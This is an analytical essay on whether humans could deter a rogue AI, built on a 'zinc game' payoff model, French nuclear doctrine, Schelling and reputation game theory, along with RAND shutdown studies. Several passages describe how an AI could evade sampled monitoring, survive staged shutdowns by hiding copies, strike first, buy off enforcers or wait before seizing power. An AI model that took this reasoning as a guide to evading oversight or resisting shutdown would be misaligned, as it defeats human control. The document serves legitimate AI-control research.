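France built its nuclear force to deter the Soviet Union, which it could not have defeated. General Pierre Gallois, one of the strategists behind the force, called this deterrence of the strong by the weak. He reasoned that even on the most pessimistic assumptions, French bombers could destroy ten Soviet cities, and that France was not worth ten cities to the Soviet Union. Fried's *What Has Really Changed in French Nuclear Doctrine* quotes Charles de Gaulle stating the principle in 1963: "deterrence is proportional to the stake." France has traditionally wanted only enough weapons to do damage that an attacker would find unacceptable, rather than parity with its rivals or superiority over them.

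The AI's side of the zinc game works in the same way. Its condition for preferring trade can also be written

p(S + P) ≥ S − E.

The left side is the AI's average loss if the humans attempt a sanction, and the right side is how much more it would gain from theft than from honest trade. The AI's strength matters only insofar as it changes these numbers. An AI a thousand times more capable than any human would do at least as well by paying for the zinc if stealing it brought an extra 6 but carried a one-in-five chance of leaving it 30 worse off.

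The comparison with France also begins to fail because the prizes differ in size. France was a modest prize that the Soviet Union could do without. An AI that wanted all the zinc on Earth would gain far more from robbing humanity as a whole than the Soviet Union would have gained from taking France. If S were 100 instead of 10, with E and P unchanged, the sanction would have to work at least 80 percent of the time to deter the theft.

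French nuclear doctrine also assumes that the weapons will reach their targets. In a March 2026 speech, President Macron said that no state, "however powerful, could shield itself" from them, as quoted in the Japan Institute of International Affairs commentary *"Forward Deterrence" and the New Age of France's Nuclear Deterrence* (2026). An immune AI is by definition an adversary that could shield itself, and it may be able to do so by moving or copying itself, which a city cannot do.

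The punisher must also survive long enough to carry out the sanction. As Fried explains, France has kept at least one missile submarine hidden at sea at all times since the 1970s, so that it could retaliate even after a surprise attack. Humans have no obvious equivalent against an AI. They would punish it through computer networks, power supplies and data centres, and it might already be inside all of them.

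Without a hidden reserve, each side may have reason to strike first, even if both would rather cooperate. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes a security dilemma of this kind, in which humans fear that an AI will gain the upper hand and the AI expects them to try to shut it down. French submarines reduce this danger between states because France could still retaliate after a surprise attack. A threat to punish an AI could increase the danger if the AI were able to disable the people making the threat.

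In one respect, France's position was close to that of humans in the middle range. If the Soviet army had already invaded, firing the missiles would have killed millions of Russians and probably brought about the destruction of France, without recovering anything. De Gaulle saw the same weakness in the American promise to defend Europe, which he argued had become less credible once the Soviet Union could match the United States in nuclear weapons. France's threat was more believable because its own survival was at stake, but carrying it out would still have been ruinous. Nor can anyone show that the threat worked, since the Soviet Union may never have wanted to invade. The French case supports the claim that a weak party can have an effective threat, but it is much weaker evidence that the threat would be credible.

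### Whether a rogue AI would respond to threats

Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), writing from Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, doubt that deterrence would work on an AI outside human control. Their defence paper, *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, argues that deterrence needs an adversary that can perceive threats, weigh consequences and change its behaviour to avoid punishment. They think a highly capable, self-preserving rogue AI is unlikely to have the incentives or make decisions in the way that deterrence requires. Once it can replicate, manipulate information and secure its own computing power or energy, economic sanctions, legal liability and even military force may lose their effect. They conclude that the promise of retaliation cannot coerce such an AI, and recommend preparing dedicated teams and resources for when a malicious AI escapes.

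Their argument combines two claims that need different evidence. The first is that replication and an independent energy supply would make the AI hard to hurt, which is the same immunity Thompson discusses. The second is that the AI would not weigh costs. This goes further than Thompson, who expects even a misaligned ASI to avoid waste and respond to incentives. Generous and colleagues offer no model or experiment to support the second claim, and it fits badly with their description of the AI as self-preserving. An agent that wants to survive, and is clever enough to secure its own power supply, has good reason to take account of people who might destroy it. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) reviews tests in which some AI agents acted to avoid being shut down, though it found no confirmed cases outside research settings.

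A threat would still fail to deter some AIs. One might care only about finishing a task and not mind being shut down the next day. Another might expect humans to shut it down however it behaved, which is the problem Salib and Goldstein raise. Neither AI is irrational, because each correctly concludes that the sanction makes stealing no worse for it.

Generous and colleagues argue that deterrence might also fail because attackers are hard to identify. An aggressor has to think it might get caught, and AI could make cyberattacks and slow-acting biological weapons very hard to trace. In the zinc game, the AI is deterred if the chance that humans identify the thief, multiplied by the chance that a sanction against a known thief succeeds, reaches 0.20. If such sanctions succeed 60 percent of the time, humans need to identify the thief only a third of the time. They can therefore leave two thirds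 of thefts unsolved and still deter the AI, provided that they do not punish the wrong one.

A sophisticated AI might also ignore threats as a matter of policy, since people have little reason to threaten someone who is known never to give way. The policy would benefit the AI in the middle range, where the humans do not want to carry out the sanction and would make the threat only in the hope of changing the AI's behaviour. When p is above 0.46, the policy would be a mistake, because the humans would attempt the sanction for the sake of the zinc even if the AI was known to be stubborn. With p at 0.6, the AI would average −8 from the theft, compared with 4 from paying.

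## What a sanction costs the people who impose it

So far k, the cost of attempting a sanction, has been a single number, but a real sanction has several costs. Somebody has to work out which AI committed the theft and then carry out the penalty. People lose whatever work the AI was doing for them, and bystanders who depend on the same computers or power lines suffer. The AI may retaliate, and if it has interests, hurting it may be wrong.

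k includes only what the humans would still have to pay after the theft. A government that monitors AIs around the clock pays for the monitoring whether or not any of them steals, so the expense gives it no reason to leave a theft it discovers unpunished.

### Finding the culprit

*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) predicts that capable AI agents will be expensive to monitor, especially if they work at superhuman speed and scale. People often hire an agent because they lack the skill to do a job themselves, and then they also lack the skill to check the agent's work. Other AIs could do the checking, but they may fail in the same ways as the AIs they watch.

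Checking only a sample of an AI's actions saves money but tends to miss harm that takes only a few actions. In *Controlling the options AIs can pursue*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith calculates that if overseers check one action in a thousand, an AI that needs only five harmful actions to escape has a 99.5 percent chance that nobody checks any of them. To have a 90 percent chance of catching it, the overseers would have to check about 37 percent of everything it did. They would also have to check quickly, because the AI could escape before a delayed review caught it.

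Humans may notice the harm at once and still not know who caused it. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a crisis exercise called Robot Insurgency, which the American research organization RAND ran four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025. Fifty people took part, 17 of them current or former US officials and the rest analysts. Participants played the president's senior national security advisers in two-hour sessions.

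In the first turn, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was behind it. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learned that the attackers were uncontrolled AI agents that had spread through computer systems worldwide and were taking over factories.

Before the players knew who was responsible for the attack, their advice depended on whom they suspected. If it was China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted China's help in locking down networks as fast as possible. The United States could hardly mobilize against China and ask for its help at the same time. Some players therefore looked for steps that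 made sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised. Not knowing the culprit gave them a reason to wait, but they also feared further attacks, which made them favour more aggressive and disruptive measures.

Four sessions with a scripted AI are some evidence of how officials would reason, but they cannot show how likely such an attack is or whether any response would work. The officials in these sessions thought they could not choose a response until they knew whom they were responding to.

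Punishing the wrong party affects the humans' decision in much the same way as a sanction that fails. Suppose that sanctioning the AI would cost 10 and recover 80, but that striking an innocent country by mistake would recover nothing and cost a further 1,000. If q is the chance that the AI is guilty, the humans should act only if

80q > 10 + 1,000(1 − q),

which requires them to be about 94 percent sure. If the mistake cost only 50, they could act at 46 percent. A fine on one company's AI may need much weaker evidence than an attack on computers in another country.

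### Losing the AI's work

Kolt points out that terminating an AI agent may be too costly or impractical if a great deal depends on it. Carlsmith gives the extreme case of an AI fighting a war. Its operators may notice it starting to seize power while they can still freeze it, but freezing it may lead the enemy to invade.

The more people rely on an AI, the more they lose by sanctioning it, and the loss can grow much faster than the AI's share of the work. If an insurance company switches off an AI that handles a tenth of its claims, its staff have about 11 percent more to do, which they can probably manage with overtime. If the AI handles nine tenths, the remaining staff have ten times as much to do, and by then few of them may remember how to settle the difficult claims. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, uses the term "slow capture" for the society-wide version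 of this, in which people come to depend on AI over several years, lose their own skills and gradually lose control without any AI rebelling.

*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) describes advanced AI as becoming part of complex economic, technical and social systems, and argues that national AI strategies should make resilience a core element. If reliance on AI keeps growing, k will rise even if the AIs become no better at evading punishment. An AI that humans would readily have punished for a theft one year might get away with the same theft three years later because a hospital system runs on it by then. A patient AI could therefore make itself useful before it steals.

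Competition would limit this effect. If the insurer can move its claims to another company's AI within a day, it loses only a day's work and the cost of switching. Competition doesn't provide this protection if the rival service runs on copies of the same model.

A fine avoids the problem because the AI keeps working. But Kolt warns that designing AI agents to value money or freedom, so that penalties would affect them, could backfire. An AI that valued its own money would have a conflict of interest with the people it worked for, and one that valued its freedom would have reason to resist being switched off.

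### Stopping an AI that has spread

If copies of the AI are already running all over the world, harm to bystanders may be the worst consequence of a sanction. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), also from RAND, examines three extreme measures that the United States might be able to take quickly and alone. The paper considers them as ways to defeat an AI that threatens humanity and does not address deterrence. A government that threatened to use them as punishment would face the same consequences.

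The first measure is to explode nuclear weapons in space. Each explosion would send an electromagnetic pulse to the ground. At its peak of 50,000 volts per metre, the pulse would induce about 500 volts in a one-centimetre antenna, which could destroy small components connected to it. But each pulse would exceed three quarters of that strength over only about 100,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of Iceland. Covering the mainland United States would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land about 150, with pauses between them for the atmosphere to recover.

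Even then the computers might survive. A windowless building with metal siding weakens the pulse tenfold, and Vermeer thinks large computing facilities may be especially well shielded. Nobody can find out how much damage a pulse would do without setting one off. A pulse might work better against power grids, but people need those too, and an AI with shielded robots or good backups could end up stronger relative to humans than before. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for the start of a nuclear war and fire back.

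The second measure is to shut down the internet, so that the AI's copies can no longer spread or coordinate. Vermeer considers three ways of doing it:

- **Routing.** About 200,000 networks tell one another which routes data should take. If all the largest backbone providers withdrew their routes at once, nearly the whole internet would become unreachable. Most of these providers are probably outside the United States, however, and a capable AI might find other routes.
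- **Names.** The domain name system translates website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organizations run its 13 root servers, and nine of the twelve have their headquarters in the United States. If the servers went down, stored copies of their records would keep most lookups working for about a day, and an AI could use the numerical addresses directly.
- **Cables and exchanges.** The internet has more than 1,500 exchange points and, counting those still planned, over 600 undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 biggest exchanges and some key groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but satellites and private links would still carry some.

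Banks, traffic control, emergency services and industrial plants all depend on the internet, so shutting it down would do massive economic harm. The shutdown would only contain the AI, so people would still have to find and remove every copy, and organize the search without the internet.

The third measure is to send other AI programs after the rogue one. Vermeer describes "digital vermin", which would copy themselves from machine to machine and use up the computing power that the rogue AI needs, and a "hunter/killer" AI that would track down its copies and delete them. These would do less damage to infrastructure than the other two measures, and he thinks they look more likely to work, but they are also the most speculative. A hunter that its makers tightly restrict may lose to an opponent with no such limits, and an unrestricted one might become a second rogue AI. The hunter's best advantage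 is that it could use whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to take computing power from machines it had broken into.

Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable or effective against an AI that has spread worldwide. In the zinc game's terms, p is low and k is enormous, so these tools could be worth trying only if the humans would otherwise lose almost everything. The AI would know that no government would shut down the internet to recover some zinc.

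Gruetzemacher suggests that humans should take a measure only when the damage from the incident is roughly as great as the damage the measure would do. He also expects a large jump in scale after the mildest measures, because an AI that has spread beyond one data centre is unlikely to have stopped at two or three. An AI could therefore do more harm than isolating one building would prevent, but not enough to justify shutting down a region, and by his rule humans would have to tolerate that harm.

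### Retaliation

In the earlier calculation, the AI retaliated only if the sanction failed. But an AI that saw the sanction coming might strike first, and humans would then suffer the loss R even if they went on to punish it successfully. The attempt would be worth making only if

prH > k + R.

With the earlier numbers, p would have to exceed 0.75 instead of 0.46.

Whether the AI strikes first depends partly on what it thinks the humans will do next. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that under today's law, humans and AIs will probably be in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by permanently disempowering the other, whatever the other does. An AI that views its position this way could easily see a small penalty as the first step towards its destruction. Gruetzemacher adds that an AI expecting its makers to replace it soon may take large risks, because it has little to gain by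 waiting. A temporary cut in computing power might therefore provoke a much more violent response than the cut itself would justify, unless the AI had good reason to believe the humans would stop there.

### Whether it is wrong to threaten an AI

Carlsmith opposes punishing AIs, partly on moral grounds. He thinks they could well be moral patients, meaning beings whose interests matter for their own sake. The people threatening them would already have created them, shaped their motives and limited their choices. He finds adding threats especially disturbing if the AIs have no fair way to opt out of the arrangement. He thinks any punishment of an AI should at least be as humane and proportionate as people believe punishment of humans should be, and he suspects that the way societies actually punish humans is too low a standard.

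Carlsmith also thinks threats are dangerous, and writes that "a world filled with executed threats sucks for tons of its inhabitants". Someone who makes a threat commits to making things worse for another agent, even if carrying out the threat would achieve nothing else. He considers conflicts of this kind between powerful agents to be basically the worst way the future could go wrong, and he does not want humans to start them.

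He does not object to everything an AI would dislike. Retraining a model is not a threat in his sense if its makers mainly want to fix it. He is also more open to withholding a reward, because refusing to pay a plumber who tried to steal from you is different from trying to hurt him. By the same reasoning, taking back stolen zinc looks acceptable because humans want the zinc for its own sake, but a penalty that serves only to hurt the AI does not.

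In a single encounter, humans have no selfish reason to carry out a penalty that only hurts the AI, so Carlsmith and Thompson would both advise against it. They could disagree about whether to threaten it beforehand. If the threat was certain to deter the theft, humans would lose nothing by making it, and Thompson's way of counting would favour it. Carlsmith would still worry about a world where powerful agents deal with one another through threats.

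The opposing view is that AI systems have no welfare to weigh. A chess program plays to win, but losing is not bad for it because it feels nothing. If the same is true of a superintelligence, shutting it down wrongs nobody, and any harm people accept to spare it is needless. Bentham's test for punishment would then give the same answer as Thompson's, because the offender would have no suffering to count.

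Humans could learn exactly which sanctions change an AI's behavior without learning whether any of them make it suffer. An AI might avoid a shutdown because it would suffer, or only because it could not pursue its goals while switched off.

Even if AIs have no welfare, Carlsmith's argument about danger still applies, because it requires only that they can make and carry out threats. The argument is less convincing for the AI in Thompson's model, which would presumably threaten people whenever doing so benefited it, no matter how considerately they had treated it. Carlsmith grants that the game theory can get complicated.

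### Paying in advance

Humans can move much of the cost to before the theft. Suppose the k of 90 in the earlier example breaks down as follows.

| Cost remaining after the theft | Without preparation | With preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying the AI | 5 | 5 |
| Carrying out the penalty | 5 | 1 |
| Doing without the AI's work | 60 | 12 |
| Harm to bystanders | 20 | 2 |
| Total (k) | 90 | 20 |

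Preparation brings k below the threshold of 80, so the humans gain B from trade instead of losing 100 to theft. The preparation is therefore worth up to 100 + B to them, even though they never use it. Someone who knew only that the backup systems had gone unused for ten years might recommend scrapping them.

A bond is probably the easiest sanction to carry out. The AI would deposit something it valued with a court before anyone traded with it, and the court would keep the deposit if the AI stole. Nobody would have to hunt for the AI's assets, and the court could use the deposit to compensate the victims. If the AI kept the stolen zinc, the bond would have to be worth more to it than the extra 6 it gains by stealing. A bond deters only an AI that foresees losing it, but an AI that foresees this also has time to break into the court's accounts, or to wait until it can steal something worth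 more than the bond.

Limits on computing power can burden humans almost as little if humans build them into the hardware. Gruetzemacher suggests that autonomous robots should need regular cryptographic authorization from a system that humans control, with the hardware enforcing the rule so that no software could override it. If AI chips worked the same way, people could punish an AI by declining to renew its permission. Such a limit can work even if the AI knows about it, because it relies on physics and mathematics rather than on outwitting the AI. It would fail if the AI broke the encryption, obtained chips without the lock or persuaded the people with the keys to renew. In two of RAND's exercises, players also worried that putting a shutdown switch in so many products could threaten security and civil rights.

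Staged shutdown plans reduce the harm to bystanders by starting small. Gruetzemacher's plan first isolates a single facility, then groups of data centres, networks and robots, and finally shuts down power and industrial production. Vermeer adds that countries that had planned together could carry out many local shutdowns instead of one global one. Starting small suits an AI that has just escaped and still depends on a few identifiable computers. An AI that has prepared for a shutdown would treat each stage as a warning of the next. Gruetzemacher imagines one that hides pieces of itself on household devices, along with a small program that follows the news and reassembles the AI once people relax the restrictions. To guard against this, people would have to keep the restrictions in place longer, and the burden on them would grow every day.

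Backup systems hold up better against an AI that expects them, because they reduce what humans lose and do not depend on restricting the AI. A hospital with its own generator and paper records could keep treating patients even if the AI knew about both. In all four of RAND's exercises, players wanted backups for critical infrastructure such as finance, food and health care. Gruetzemacher would probably start with food, since researchers have already studied how to feed people after a catastrophe, though he says no state has acted on their work. He argues that leaders are more likely to order a drastic shutdown if they know people will survive it, which makes the threat of one more credible to an AI. He has no data on how leaders or AIs would react. The AI might still try to sabotage the backups beforehand, so people would have to keep them off the network and test them regularly, which would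 cost money even in years when nothing went wrong.

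## Commitment, reputation and punishment by others

Backups and bonds reduce what humans lose by imposing a sanction, but they do little about retaliation. The prospect of retaliation can make humans unwilling to punish an AI that they could still deter. In the earlier example with p at 0.3, attempting a sanction leaves humans at −121 on average, while doing nothing leaves them at −100. They would gain if they could commit to attempting the sanction before the AI chose how to act.

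### Tying one's own hands

Countries with nuclear weapons face the same difficulty. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1960) lists several ways to make a threat of retaliation believable. A country can stretch a "trip wire" across the enemy's path, so that an advance sets off the response. It can stake its honour on responding. It can give the weapons, and the responsibility for using them, to whichever ally is most determined to retaliate.

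People who stake their honour on a threat have more to lose by backing down, and a deposit of money can have the same effect. Suppose the humans deposit 22 with a neutral bank, which keeps it if a theft goes unpunished. Doing nothing after a theft would then leave them at −122, so they would rather punish. The AI could undo the arrangement by secretly offering to refund the 22.

Delegating punishment works if the new punisher has less to fear from retaliation. Suppose the AI would retaliate by blacking out cities, and the government delegates punishment to a mining town with its own generator. The town would spend 10 and recover 24 on average, so it would punish the AI. But the cities would still lose power, so the AI might reasonably expect the cities to stop the town.

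A trip wire punishes automatically, without a human decision. For example, software could cut the power to the AI's data centres whenever zinc left a warehouse without payment. But the AI might break into the software, and a faulty sensor could start a conflict when the AI had taken nothing. Most governments would want an official to be able to cancel the response, and the AI would then only have to predict whether the official would cancel it.

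A threat can still work when there is some doubt that it would be carried out. Schelling called one version "the threat that leaves something to chance". History News Network's *Nuclear Deterrence and Things Left to Chance* retells his story of two climbers roped together beside a crevasse, each trying to win an argument. Neither would believe a threat to jump, because both would die. In a similar example from the History News Network, one person dances closer and closer to a cliff edge, and the one willing to accept the greater risk of an accidental fall wins.

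In the zinc game, if the humans are certain to attempt the sanction, the AI's average payoff from theft falls from 10 to 1. Deterring theft only requires the payoff to fall to 4, so a system that launched the sanction slightly more than two times in three would be enough. If the threat failed, the humans' extra loss would then average about 14 instead of 21. This also limits how much discretion the humans can keep, because the AI will steal if it thinks the official will cancel the sanction more than a third of the time.

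Schelling also warns that if any offence will bring all-out retaliation, an enemy who means to offend has every reason to begin with an all-out attack. A system that automatically shut down every copy of the AI in response to the theft of one truckload of zinc would have this flaw.

### How likely the threat must be to work

A binding threat is a gamble, because the humans must carry it out if it fails. Suppose honest trade is worth 10 to them (B = 10), and let d be the chance that the threat deters the AI. With the threat they get 10 if it works and −121 on average if it doesn't. Without it the AI steals and they get −100. The threat is worth making if

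10d − 121(1 − d) > −100,

which means that d must exceed 21/131, or about 16 percent.

| Chance that the sanction works | Extra loss from punishing a theft | Chance of deterrence needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 27.5 | 20% |
| 0.3 | 21 | 16% |
| 0.4 | 8 | 7% |

The required chance is low because a successful threat saves the humans 110, while a failed one adds only 21 to a loss they would have suffered anyway. If the threat fails they will regret having made it, but it can still have been a sensible choice, just as insuring a house can be sensible even if the house never burns down.

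This reasoning doesn't justify threatening Thompson's immune AI. Punishing that AI would add 10 to the humans' losses, so a threat would need only an 8 percent chance of deterring it to be worthwhile. But the chance is zero if the AI knows it is immune, because committing to a punishment doesn't make it hurt. A threat could work only if the AI underestimated its own immunity, which a superintelligence is unlikely to do. Thompson's conclusion therefore still holds for the AI he describes, though it doesn't extend to one that humans could hurt but would prefer not to fight.

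### Reputation and the chain store

Humans who cannot commit to punishment in advance might still punish one theft to discourage the next. The economist Reinhard Selten showed that this is harder to justify than it looks. In his example, a chain store operates in, say, twenty towns. In each town in turn, a local rival decides whether to open a competing shop. If one opens, the chain can share the market or start a price war, which loses money for both. It seems obvious that the chain should fight the first few rivals to scare off the rest.

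Backward induction gives the opposite answer. In the twentieth town the chain has no later rivals to deter, so it shares the market, and the rival, knowing this, opens a shop. A price war in the nineteenth town therefore cannot affect the twentieth, so the chain shares the market in the nineteenth too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier town, so the chain never fights. In *The Chain Store Paradox*, Selten (1974) found the conflict between this argument and plausible behaviour disturbing, and suggested that explaining actual behaviour would require a theory of limited rationality.

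Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, found a solution in which everyone is rational. They assume that the rivals think the chain probably dislikes price wars, but see a small chance that it enjoys them. If the chain ever shares a market, everyone learns that it dislikes price wars, and every later rival moves in. A chain that dislikes price wars therefore fights in the early towns to hide this. The rivals expect it to fight and stay away, so it seldom has to.

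Kreps and Wilson note that the analysis is the same for a single rival with repeated chances to enter, and the zinc game at p = 0.3 has the same structure as theirs. An unpunished theft gives the AI 6 more than trade, and a theft followed by an attempted sanction gives it 3 less than trade. So in the last round, the AI trades only if it thinks the chance that the humans actually like punishing is above 2/3. With n rounds left, the chance only has to be above (2/3)ⁿ. If the AI puts the chance at one in ten, it trades until five rounds remain. At one in a thousand, it trades until seventeen remain, whether the game lasts fifty rounds or five thousand.

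Governments have an advantage here, because people punish out of anger even when it doesn't benefit them, and an AI that has read about human history will know this. But a superintelligence might be able to tell quite accurately which officials are angry and which are pretending.

Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, reached a similar result in a different way. In their model, rivals think the established firm might be following a simple rule, such as always fighting. A reputation is worth more the longer the firm expects to use it and the more it values later profits. Milgrom and Roberts suggest that Procter & Gamble may have kept its Folger's coffee out of New York because of the fierce price wars that had followed its entry into other eastern markets. Their result also depends on at least some rivals doing worse by entering and facing a price war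 than by staying out. An AI immune to sanctions would not do worse by facing them, so no reputation for toughness would deter it.

If the game has no fixed end and the discount factor is 0.9, a gain of 1 in every later period is worth 9 now. Preventing a theft is worth 110 to the humans. If punishing today's theft permanently raised the chance of deterring each later one by x, the gain would be worth 990x now, which exceeds the extra loss of 21 when x is above about 0.02. The humans could therefore have good reason to attempt a sanction that fails seven times in ten, provided that it made each later theft about two percentage points less likely.

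That figure is probably too optimistic, because it is based on the assumption that the AI remembers one punishment forever and the humans never have to repeat it. The AI might instead steal in every round unless the humans have punished every earlier theft, and even then be deterred only some of the time. In that case, punishing every theft would have to prevent about 18 percent of later thefts to leave the humans better off.

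A reputation also depends on what others can see. In *Reputation and Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, Adolph and Wolfstetter (1996) found that if rivals observe a firm's commitments imperfectly, committing becomes useless, reputation stops working and the chain store paradox returns. Governments like to keep cyber operations secret, but a secret sanction would do little to convince other AIs that humans punish theft.

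### When the first offence is the last

All of these arguments depend on later rounds. If the AI's first offence is to take over the world, the humans have no later thefts to prevent, and the extra loss of 21 gains them nothing. If they had a one in ten chance of regaining enough control to resume trading, the punishment would have to raise the chance of deterrence by 21 percentage points instead of 2. If their chance of recovery were below about 2 percent, even perfect deterrence afterwards would not make up for the loss. A takeover would also make H and R much larger than in the example.

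Kreps and Wilson's model has the same weakness, because reputation fades as the end approaches, and the AI may be able to choose when the end comes. It could trade honestly for ten years and then seize power. Until then, the humans would have no theft to punish and so no chance to show that they are tough. If the AI expects to grow stronger, it has another reason to wait. Humans could gain some reputation for toughness by punishing weaker AIs in the meantime, but a record of fining AIs for stealing zinc would be weak evidence that people would fight on after losing control of their power stations.

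### What the AI can do in return

The AI can use commitment too. Baliga and Sjöström (2024), in *Causes of War*, quote Schelling's example of two people who haggle by letter. Whoever makes a firm final offer first wins, because the other can only take it or leave it. But if each signs such a letter before the other's arrives, they cannot make a deal. In the 1750s, France and Britain both built forts in the Ohio valley to support their claims to it. Neither government wanted a war, but local forces clashed and neither side would withdraw. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, if the burden of trying to commit is small enough, both sides sometimes try, and some of those attempts end in war.

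An AI may be much better than a government at making commitments. DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* considers commitments that advanced AIs might be able to make and humans could not. An AI might adopt a program that demands everything if it can prove the other side will eventually give in, and otherwise accepts half. DiGiovanni is writing about bargaining between AIs, but such a program would be especially dangerous against humans, because it would make its largest demands of the people most likely to back down, and a superintelligence would be good at finding them.

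The AI could also avoid learning what humans had committed to until it had made its own commitment. DiGiovanni suggests that an agent might do this because a commitment influences only someone who knows about it. An AI might be able to commit itself by rewriting its own code before a parliament had scheduled a debate on a law requiring punishment. Passing the law would take months, and the debate would have to be public.

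An automatic response deters the AI only if humans show it that the response really is automatic, which may mean letting it examine the design. But the better the AI understands the design, the more easily it can disable the response.

If both sides have reputations to protect, the fight may go on longer. In Kreps and Wilson's second model, each side is unsure how tough the other is. As in a game of chicken, each may keep fighting even when this leaves it worse off in the short run, in the hope that the other will give up first. An AI might therefore go on stealing through several painful sanctions to convince humans that sanctions don't work, and a patient AI would have a long time to benefit from the result.

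### Whether it is rational to ignore threats

The AI's boldest countermove is a policy of never giving in to threats. If the policy dissuades the humans from binding themselves to a threat, the AI gets 10. If they bind themselves anyway, the AI gets 1 on average by ignoring them, compared with 4 from trading. When the humans would otherwise make the threat, the policy is therefore better than giving in if it has more than a one-in-three chance of dissuading them. But the humans will go ahead if they see more than a 16 percent chance that the AI will give in, so the AI must make them at least 84 percent sure that it won't. Announcing the policy isn't enough, because an AI that secretly meant to give in would announce it too.

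Whether the AI should still ignore a threat that is already binding depends on what rationality requires, which is disputed. On the usual view, an agent should choose the available action that will cause the best outcome. Since the humans have already bound themselves, the AI gets 4 from trade and 1 from theft, so it should trade. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who both write about the dangers of AI, defend a rival view called functional decision theory. On this view, an agent should choose as if it were deciding what its reasoning recommends everywhere that anyone carries out or predicts that reasoning. An AI that reasons this way may ignore the threat, because humans who can predict that it ignores threats will usually not make them.

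The theory is controversial. *On Functional Decision Theory*, a philosophy referee's published report on Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, argues that their account is wrong. In the zinc game, the obvious objection is that the humans have already made the threat, so a policy that usually prevents threats has failed this time, and the AI loses 3 by sticking to it. A defender could reply that the AI would face many more threats if it dropped the policy whenever it failed. This reply is persuasive when the humans can predict the AI well, but it gives the AI little reason to ignore a threat from people who would have made it regardless of what they expected the AI to do.

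Humans could likewise adopt a policy of punishing theft even when they know that the AI ignores threats. If both sides held to their policies, the AI would steal and the humans would punish it every time, which is worse for both than trade. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* argues more generally that a strategy can be the best choice under uncertainty and still lead to a conflict that leaves everyone worse off. Even extremely intelligent agents might therefore fight. In *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things* (2022), Soares, posting as So8res, called it a common confusion to think that agents using theories like his are "genial and friendly for each other".

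Ignoring threats therefore helps an AI if it can show humans this policy before they commit themselves, and harms it otherwise. An AI that understood humans far better than they understood it might have trouble proving that it would never yield. The AI could read humans much more easily, but it would often see that they wanted to avoid the fight.

### Allied AIs

Humans might do better to leave punishment to a party with less to fear from the offending AI. RAND, for example, has proposed a specialized AI that would hunt down a rogue one. More generally, humans could rely on an ally as strong as the AI that stole from them. If such an ally raised the chance of success from 0.3 to 0.6, the threat of punishment would become credible without any commitment device, and the AI would trade rather than steal.

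The ally also has to hand over what it recovers. If it kept half, r would fall from 0.8 to 0.4, and a sanction would be worth attempting only if p were above 0.67. Humans would then lose more by calling in the ally than by putting up with the theft. The ally might attack the thief anyway to get its share, and humans would have to bear the consequences.

Humans could not discipline this ally by threatening it, because it would be as hard to punish as the AI it was policing. They would have to rely on its goals or its interests. If its makers had succeeded in giving it human goals, it might be an excellent enforcer. But the method that produced it could presumably have produced other trustworthy AIs, and the hard part would be knowing whether the method had worked. If the ally were selfish, the thief could buy it off with half the stolen zinc and keep 5, which is still more than the 4 it would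 get from honest trade.

Thompson considers rival AIs of equal strength, each able to take what it likes from the humans in its own area and nothing from the other AIs. In his model, the rivals protect humans by giving them somewhere else to go, not by policing one another, and that protection disappears if the AIs collude. He also suggests that a very powerful AI might bind itself, for example to a fixed tax rate, because people would produce more if they knew how much they could keep. Rulers have sometimes done this, but subjects could often make trouble for a king who broke his word, and humans could not do the same to an immune AI. They would have to trust its code, which they might not understand, or trust its rivals to enforce its commitment, when those rivals might prefer to take a share of the taxes.

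### A friendly AI that does not exist yet

In 2007 Rolf Nelson proposed an enforcer that a rogue AI could not attack, because nobody would have built it yet. Humans might one day create a friendly superintelligence that could run simulations of rogue AIs deciding what to do with humanity. A real rogue AI could not be sure that it wasn't in one of these simulations, so it might behave well in case it was. This challenges the immunity assumption, since even an AI that can evade every government on Earth cannot escape whoever controls the computer it is running on.

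Nelson (2007), in *Things that could go wrong*, thought the idea had a small but not negligible chance of working. He listed several kinds of AI that it would not deter: one that destroys the world before considering that it could be in a simulation, one programmed to assume that its world is real, one that cares only about things outside any simulation, and one with a basic goal of never letting anyone manipulate it. *Message to Any Future AI*, a later paper that takes up Nelson's idea, is written as a message for an AI to find and argues that the AI is probably being tested for its benevolence.

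In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Matolcsi (2024) replaces the threat with a reward. He proposes that a successful future civilization give ten real planets to any simulated AI that takes power, leaves the humans on Earth free and unharmed, and changes its own code so that it will never harm them. An AI that refuses gets at most a server to run on. Matolcsi opposes threatening AIs, mainly because he thinks it would be wrong, and he accepts that a smart AI might ignore a threat anyway.

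An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible loses one planet by sparing humanity if its world is real, and gains ten if its world is a simulation. It should therefore spare humanity if it thinks the chance that it is in such a simulation is greater than one in eleven. The AI could lose far more than a planet, because leaving the Earth habitable might delay its expansion into space. Matolcsi cites an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that each year of delay puts about one part in five billion of the reachable universe permanently out of reach. Matolcsi thinks future humans would have enough resources to compensate the AI for this too.

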